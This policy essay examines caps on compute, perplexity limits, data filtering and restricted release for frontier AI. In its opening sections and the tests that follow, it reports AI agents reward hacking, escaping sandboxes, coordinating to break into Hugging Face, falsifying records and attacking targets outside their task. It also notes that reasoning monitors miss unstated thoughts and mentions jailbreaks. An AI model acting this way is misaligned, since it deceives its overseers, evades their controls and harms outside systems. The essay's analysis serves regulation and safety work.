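Much of what happened was reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI had published work on this problem a decade earlier. OpenAI's report explains how training can strengthen the behavior. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and submit it, and the training process rewarded the copy. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this sort of cheating, and attempts to get around the limits of the sandbox, had become more common as training went on.

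Other organisations had seen similar behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three years before the break-in, Anderljung and colleagues had named carrying out severe cyberattacks and evading human control among a few dangerous abilities that future models might have.

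Defenders of conservative rules can therefore reply that people foresaw this kind of failure, though not the event itself. The same was true at Three Mile Island, and in both cases nobody acted in time on earlier reports of similar trouble.

The reply is weaker on the details that made the incident serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that her initial idea of what had happened was fundamentally wrong. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but hundreds had worked together. She also misjudged how much they communicated and what they were after, and did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help others or to falsify records so elaborately. Cotra studies such risks professionally and already knew that an incident had happened, so a regulator writing a list in advance would probably have done no better.

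OpenAI's safety measures were meant to restrict what each agent could do, but the company had not planned for many agents pooling what they learned. Anyone who estimated the risk by multiplying the chances of separate escapes would have wrongly treated linked failures as independent, an error aircraft engineers can also make.

A simpler precaution, running the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another, might have worked without a better list. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not done this. A truly disconnected machine blocks an agent's route to Hugging Face whatever the agent is trying to do, much as distance protected people from a reactor whatever caused the accident. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness because some research needed web pages or software packages. It now bars high-risk work from any direct or indirect route to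 the internet, with two separate layers of network control in case one fails.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later used what it had learned to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that behaves most closely to how its developers and users intend.

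On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the opposite ranking from its own simulation. It counted how often a model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside its task. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. TNW reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

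The two results are compatible because the tests involved different situations. Astra may be better at staying within the kind of limits OpenAI had just learned to test for, and more likely to break others. It is also more capable, and may finish attacks that Sol would have started but not completed. But a regulator with only one of these tests, whichever it was, would draw the wrong conclusion about the other situation. A score of 0%, like Concorde's clean record before 2000, rules out only fairly high failure rates, and only under the conditions of that test. OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

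Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra includes a measure of how often the model reasons about how people are grading or monitoring it. The company revised the text in September 2026 to clarify that the measure covers only what the model states in its written reasoning. A model that considered the grading without writing that down would score zero.

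Tests can cause the failures they are meant to detect. In July the AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access for an attack on a simulated network, and the model took two unauthorised actions outside the simulation. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how agents could use the internet, and the institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

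### How far AI meets the four conditions

AI models partly meet the requirement for a measurable parameter. Developers can count training compute and predict the average loss, and evaluators can measure many abilities after training. However, an ability score is only a lower bound, because better scaffolding or a larger budget may raise it. The yearly pressure test of a steamboat boiler also gave a lower bound, which was reassuring because the boiler could withstand at least that much pressure. For an AI model, regulators want to know the most it can do, which a lower bound doesn't show.

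AI lacks a stable link between a design parameter, such as model size, and harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that led the attack as comparable in scale to Sol, so size alone does not explain why it played the larger part. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut a model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The company has an interest in that finding, but if it holds, the same model can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another.

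Experience with one AI model is partial evidence about later ones. After several developers' models had cheated on tests, it was reasonable to expect the next one to cheat. A record of good behaviour, the kind that aviation relies on, is much weaker evidence about a model's successor than a record of bad behaviour.

Regulators can list broad classes of AI model failure, such as cheating, deception or escape from a sandbox, but not the particular events. Reactor regulators were in a similar position. An AI rule that acts on a whole class, as a containment building does, needs some quantity that regulators can reduce to make failures in that class less likely.

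The break-in suggests a few such quantities. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning effort to spend on a task. An agent with fewer connections also has fewer ways out. But these quantities describe how people run a model, and limiting them protects nobody once someone else runs it differently. Training compute is a property of the model itself, and an official can limit it before training starts. More compute generally makes models more capable, though developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less.

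## Limits on training compute and training data

Regulators who want a limit that does not depend on measuring a model's abilities have most often used training compute. Several legislatures have written compute thresholds into law that determine which models require testing, published safety procedures or accident reports. A cap, meaning an amount of compute above which nobody may train a model, would be a conservative rule in the strict sense, but so far caps have only been proposed.

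### Why regulators count compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of word fragments in the training text. For each fragment, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, the size used earlier to illustrate scaling laws, takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. If the developer multiplies both numbers by ten, the total is about 5.9 × 10^25.

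Outsiders can check a model's training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. A cloud company can see that a customer is using that many chips without learning anything about the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. Few organisations can afford that, which limits the number a regulator has to monitor.

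Evaluators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and the developer or a deceptive model could lower the results on purpose. Compute limits are harder to cheat, because with a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model.

Heim and Koessler still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts the average loss, lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but none of these links is exact. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, and treats limits on compute, on abilities and on estimated risk as serving different purposes.

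### The figures in the laws

The main laws and bills use one of two figures, a factor of ten apart:

| Measure | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators can also designate smaller models | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Issued 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
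| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties for large companies | Signed 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Extra duties for large companies | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Extra duties for large companies | Passed 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Published June 2026 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose serious risks. The three American state laws are mainly about transparency and require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

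SB 1047 went further and would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that match the industry's own practice became law.

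The $100 million cost test in SB 1047 would have exempted larger training runs over time. At Heim and Koessler's price for computation, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so by 2026 $100 million would have bought about twice as much. The bill applied only to models that met both its compute test and its cost test, so the cost test would increasingly have decided which models the bill covered.

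Policymakers set both compute figures by reference to the best models of 2023, not by estimating where harm begins. Heim and Koessler explain that the American figure was meant to catch models beyond any that then existed, and the European one to include the leading models of the time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) describes 10^26 as arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the advisory report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, presents thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. By mid-2024 a handful of models had probably crossed 10^25. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to do so within months. He reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not promised one.

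### Proposals for a cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. He wanted governments to lower the cap as training methods improved. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance which model would be dangerous, and that a laboratory might pass the critical point without noticing. An engineer could use the same reasoning to justify a safety factor.

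In 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists an estimate of about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4, 22 times MIRI's limit. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would gradually make the cap useless.

In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes ways for governments to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work and can act on its own. His plan limits training a model to 10^27 operations and running one to 10^20 operations per second.

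MIRI's figure and Aguirre's differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because MIRI wants to halt progress while Aguirre wants to leave room for powerful tools that people control. The gap also reflects how little anyone knows about the amount of compute at which danger begins. In 1852 Congress did not know the exact pressure at which a boiler would burst either, but any engineer with a sample of the iron could have estimated it to within a factor of a few.

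MIRI's low figure partly avoids this problem, because since 2023 people have used models trained with more than 10^24 operations. That experience suggests the danger point is higher, at least for the training methods of the time. It is weaker evidence about a model trained with the same compute but better methods.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, with auditors verifying the share. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. The proposal does not limit the size of individual training runs. Their illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.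 They think this is probably too little to prevent a loss of control, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

### How a margin wears away

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators who set a threshold could add a buffer of about a factor of ten, to allow for later improvements that make a finished model more capable. The same margin can be applied to a cap. Suppose that, with today's methods, a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 operations, and the cap is 10^26. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, developers can reach the same ability with g times less compute a year later, and the danger point falls to 10^27 / g^t after t years. It reaches the cap when g^t = 10, so the margin lasts

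t = log 10 / log g

years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The rate of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold margin could last from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A gain of 6 times a year is slightly faster than this range and serves here as a pessimistic assumption about the same trend.

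The rate of 60 is much less certain. Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, published it in late 2025 in an essay on the forum LessWrong and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. He fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. Depending on the measure, he got gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. His figures include improvements made after the main training run, which Ho's mostly leave out. They may also include gains specific to the tests, if developers trained their models with those tests in mind.

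Scher's rate describes how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with an ability that a larger model already has. Their developers know that the ability is achievable and can train on the larger model's answers (distillation). If everyone obeyed a cap, there would be no larger model to learn from, so Scher's figure of 60 probably overstates how fast a cap's margin would shrink. The figure is more relevant to a threshold, which allows larger models.

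Some of the margin may be gone at the start. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If the regulator's estimate of the danger point left out a fivefold improvement that developers could already make, a tenfold margin would really be twofold, and at a gain of 3 times a year it would last less than eight months.

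### Ability without more training compute

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still performed better on most tests. Epoch inferred both compute figures because OpenAI had not published them. Epoch's explanation was that developers had found extra compute more useful in the later, reward-based stages of training, and that OpenAI had done much more of that training on a smaller model. Epoch expected the pattern to be temporary, because developers would soon be using as much compute for the later stages as for the first, and total compute would then have to rise again.

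A developer who ranked models by training compute alone would therefore have put these two in the wrong order. A compute limit set between them would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Developers can also use more compute when running a model. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam when it made one attempt at each. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them, it solved 93%. The weights, and so the training compute, were the same in both cases. A cap on training compute does not limit this kind of gain, so Aguirre also proposes a cap on the compute used to run models.

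Models trained with less compute also matter in specialised fields. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools built for a single biological task need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it made sense. Researchers have not established that such tools improve steadily with compute, and data quality seems to matter more.

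Advice on which compute to count has also changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later stages usually used about 1% as much compute. The EU AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Heim had moved closer to this view by 2025, when he co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele et al., 2025). The study recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to adjusting the released model's weights. It acknowledges that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and says that the link between a model's ability and the compute used in its main training run has weakened.

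Erben and colleagues also expect any definition of training compute to give developers a reason to design around it. This is a more serious problem for a cap than for a threshold, because a developer who avoids a cap can build what the regulator wanted to prevent, while one who avoids a threshold escapes only some paperwork and testing. They suggest checking each declared run by comparing two separate estimates of its compute, one based on the hardware and one on the size of the model. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would also prompt an investigation. To find undeclared runs, officials could keep a register of large computing centres, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers and protect employees who report violations. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checking is feasible without new laws and international agreements.

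### Moving the figure and adding other triggers

Yudkowsky proposes to keep lowering the cap as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, preserving a tenfold margin would require regulators to cut a cap of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four, less than a third of the estimated compute of Anthropic's Claude 2, released in 2023. Computing also gets cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's prices, a run at the original cap cost about $70 million in 2024, and one at the lowered cap four years later would cost about $230,000. Thousands of universities and companies could afford that, so regulators would lose the advantage of having only a few developers to watch.

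Erben and colleagues argue for moving thresholds in the opposite direction. They think a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because it can't thoroughly examine many more. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Compute for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with it from 10^26 would reach 1.6 × 10^27 in two years, about 140 times the cap that would preserve the safety margin over the same period.

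A regulator can justify either figure, but only the falling one is a conservative limit. The rising one selects the most advanced models regardless of how dangerous they are, and models just below it become more capable every year. Heim and Koessler accept this because they see a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to evaluate. The evaluations then determine what safety measures each model needs. They allow a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, to start automatically at the threshold, as long as developers can drop them if tests show that the model is harmless. They would also accept stricter requirements at a threshold high enough to affect only a few rich companies.

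Heim and Koessler also argue that regulators need not lower a compute threshold as fast as training efficiency improves. Better defences may make a given ability less dangerous, and regulators may learn that they were too cautious. The NRC relaxed its emergency-cooling rule on similar grounds, but only after many experiments. The safety margin in a compute threshold shrinks as training becomes more efficient, whether or not anyone has learned more about the risk.

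Other triggers could catch models that fall below a compute threshold. The European Commission can designate such models, and CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports on a study that suggests counting a model's users. Anthropic proposes combining compute with a company's revenue or spending and having an agency review the criteria every year. It acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that the law could then add a threshold based on abilities. A bill by Senator Mark Warner already defines the models it covers by ability instead of compute, according to *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding.

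Each addition makes the selection more accurate, but a trigger based on ability depends on tests, and compute was attractive because those tests have weaknesses.

### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would account for more efficient training. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. A model with a loss of 1.94 has a perplexity of about 7.0, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely fragments of text, while a loss of 1.81 gives a perplexity of about 6.1.

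Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to agree not to pass certain levels until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. The levels would depend on perplexity and other evaluations, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common limits.

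A better training method lets a developer reach a given perplexity with less compute, but it doesn't change the perplexity, so the margin doesn't shrink in the same way. Developers can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit. Because scaling laws predict loss well, developers would often know before a run whether it would cross the limit.

Pachocki himself noted that companies would find it hard to compare their figures, that perplexity does not correspond to any particular danger, that it does not reflect improvements made after the main training run, and that nobody knows how low it can go. The third problem is serious because much recent progress has come from those later stages, as the GPT-5 case shows. The fourth matters because perplexity falls so little as compute grows. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a hundredfold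 increase in compute lowers it from 7.0 to 6.1, and even unlimited compute and text would only bring it down to about 5.4. A small error in measurement could therefore correspond to a large difference in compute.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. A developer could, for instance, build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a high perplexity, but be almost as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover analysed a simple version of the idea, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for the next few months. They would welcome it, ideally as part of a wider set of measures, but think other ways of slowing development would work better.

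### Removing hazardous text before training

Limits on compute or perplexity restrict all of a model's abilities, both useful and dangerous. A developer can instead target one danger by leaving related text out of the training data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that policy should pay more attention to data, because compute alone does not show which models are risky. A rule that excludes text can also have a safety margin, since a developer can discard doubtful documents along with clearly dangerous ones.

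The most thorough public experiment was reported in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same collection of text with different amounts of biology removed. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the looser version, a second program screened the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

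The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The filtered models did little better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biological threat text, as someone who had downloaded them might do. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million fragments of such text. Post-training safeguards failed at least ten times sooner.

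Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar approach in the same month, using a program that scored documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported that filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from about 34% to 31%, a 33% cut in the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so this experiment is weak evidence about how much knowledge filtering would remove from a larger model.

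Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to build a weapon. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in.

Filtering also doesn't control information that reaches the model after training. When O'Brien and colleagues put hazardous text into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. An agent that can search the web could find much of that text itself. A filtered model's safety therefore depends on the tools people connect to it as well as on its training data.

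Fine-tuning can undo the filtering of training data when the missing dataset is small and easy to obtain. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained its model Evo 2 on DNA sequences and left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In 2025 James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. This made the model better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade the immune system, but only weakly, scoring 0.6 where chance is 0.5.

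If a compute cap worked at all, it would work even against dangers nobody had thought of, whereas a data filter covers only the subjects its designers listed. Some subjects are much harder to filter out than biological weapons. To find security flaws, a model mostly needs to understand programming, and no developer who wants a good coding assistant will remove programming from the training data. Removing biology would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which took general skill with software.

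## Restricted release of the most capable models

A developer that cannot filter hacking skill out of a model can still restrict who uses it. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their models' strongest hacking abilities from the public and offered them to selected organisations first. Premise 1 of the objection does not cover this kind of restriction, because the restriction applies to people rather than to a property of the model. A developer can also impose it on suspicion, before anyone has measured the danger.

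### Treating an unproven ability as present

Both companies have written policies that link safety measures to levels of ability. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is at the High level for biology, roughly, if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks such an ability, so OpenAI has several times treated a model as having an ability that its tests could not rule out.

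In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate software. In the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still rated the model's biological capability as High, the first time it had done so, and applied the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Anthropic had made an equivalent decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model needed this protection, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

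The level above High is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model could reach it through hacking ability. The model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent.

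OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. During this test Astra found and used two zero-days. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a protected operating system. The precaution had covered the 26 days in which OpenAI suspected the ability but had not confirmed it.

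Like the aviation rule on single failures, this precaution does not require estimating a probability. It also suits tests that give only a lower bound, because the company acts when that bound comes near the dangerous level.

However, nobody has defined how close to a threshold is too close, so the company sets the margin by its own judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in a system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The precaution also does not help with an ability that nobody thinks to test. Tests may also become less informative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said more often than any other recent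 Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In this case it already had evidence of the dangerous ability. The announcement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted that day, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse, and in June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either.

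According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model went to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and share what they learned.

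On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to maintain software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

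Access widened again in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers that security teams could apply for. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), higher tiers bring fewer blocked requests and stricter checks on identity and security. Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. All participants must let Anthropic retain data on their use. Within six months, Anthropic had moved from drawing up a list of who got access to letting many security professionals apply.

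### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to the public in September but held back some of its functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the ordinary version would review code for security flaws but not create exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI gave the advanced functions first to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies already in its programme for trusted users. Its announcement of 1 September gave no criteria for choosing the testers.

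The next group was to get access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security teams. OpenAI describes two kinds of access, both based on the earlier GPT-5.6 models. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen hacking requests, for work such as investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red provides a separate version of the model that OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

For everyone else, protection depends on refusals and filters. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can still look for requests that get through, so OpenAI also uses programs to screen conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic's April decision was more cautious because people without access to a model cannot jailbreak it.

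### One model under two names

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in June by releasing one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also a single model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions released in November. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology.

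Because the limit lies outside the model, Anthropic can adjust it without retraining. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust. But anyone who gets past the filters or steals the weights has the abilities of Mythos. Restricting access to vetted users can also fail. In spring 2026, members of a group on the chat service Discord reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

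The US government soon had to decide how many leaks it would tolerate. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality.

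According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak that mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new.

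Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the remaining controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed, as DW reports, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic has an interest in its account, but its argument about narrow jailbreaks is sound. If every safeguard sometimes fails, a regulator has to decide how much failure is acceptable, which requires some measurement of the risk.

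Vetting also checks the user's intentions without testing how the model behaves. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The trend is encouraging, but an honest security team that received Mythos 5 in June got a model that often broke out under these conditions.

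### How long a head start lasts

Restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have similar tools. How much time they get depends largely on how soon open models catch up, because anyone can download those models' weights and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts two leading open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

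Applied to Mythos Preview, these estimates give the following head starts, counted from the day an organisation got access:

| Access from | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag | Anthropic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (first partners) | 4 months | 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| 2 June (expansion) | 2 months | 5 months | 6 to 12 months |
| 6 October (applications open) | None | 1 month | 2 to 8 months |

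The lags are averages or estimates for particular models, and Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, so open models may take longer to match it. Organisations that joined in October also received a newer model, which had its own lead over open models. Even so, organisations that join later benefit much less from the original restriction.

The lead can also be expressed as a safety factor. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that defenders' models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. The margin lasts only while developers stay ahead and keep restricting each new model. If a single leading company did not restrict its models, most of the margin would disappear. So far the practice has spread. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*,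 a report by the analyst firm Futurum, notes that Google also keeps its most capable hacking configuration behind a separate access tier.

Restricting release does not prevent harm that occurs before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The precautionary rating can help if the developer applies it to its own staff and computers as well as to customers. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and reports that the stricter controls on its research systems, which a rule about customers alone would not have required, caused "great cost and delays".

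### Defenders and researchers without access

Defenders who did have access used it heavily. The first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many had been fixed. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, work that the firm said used to take a larger team several months.

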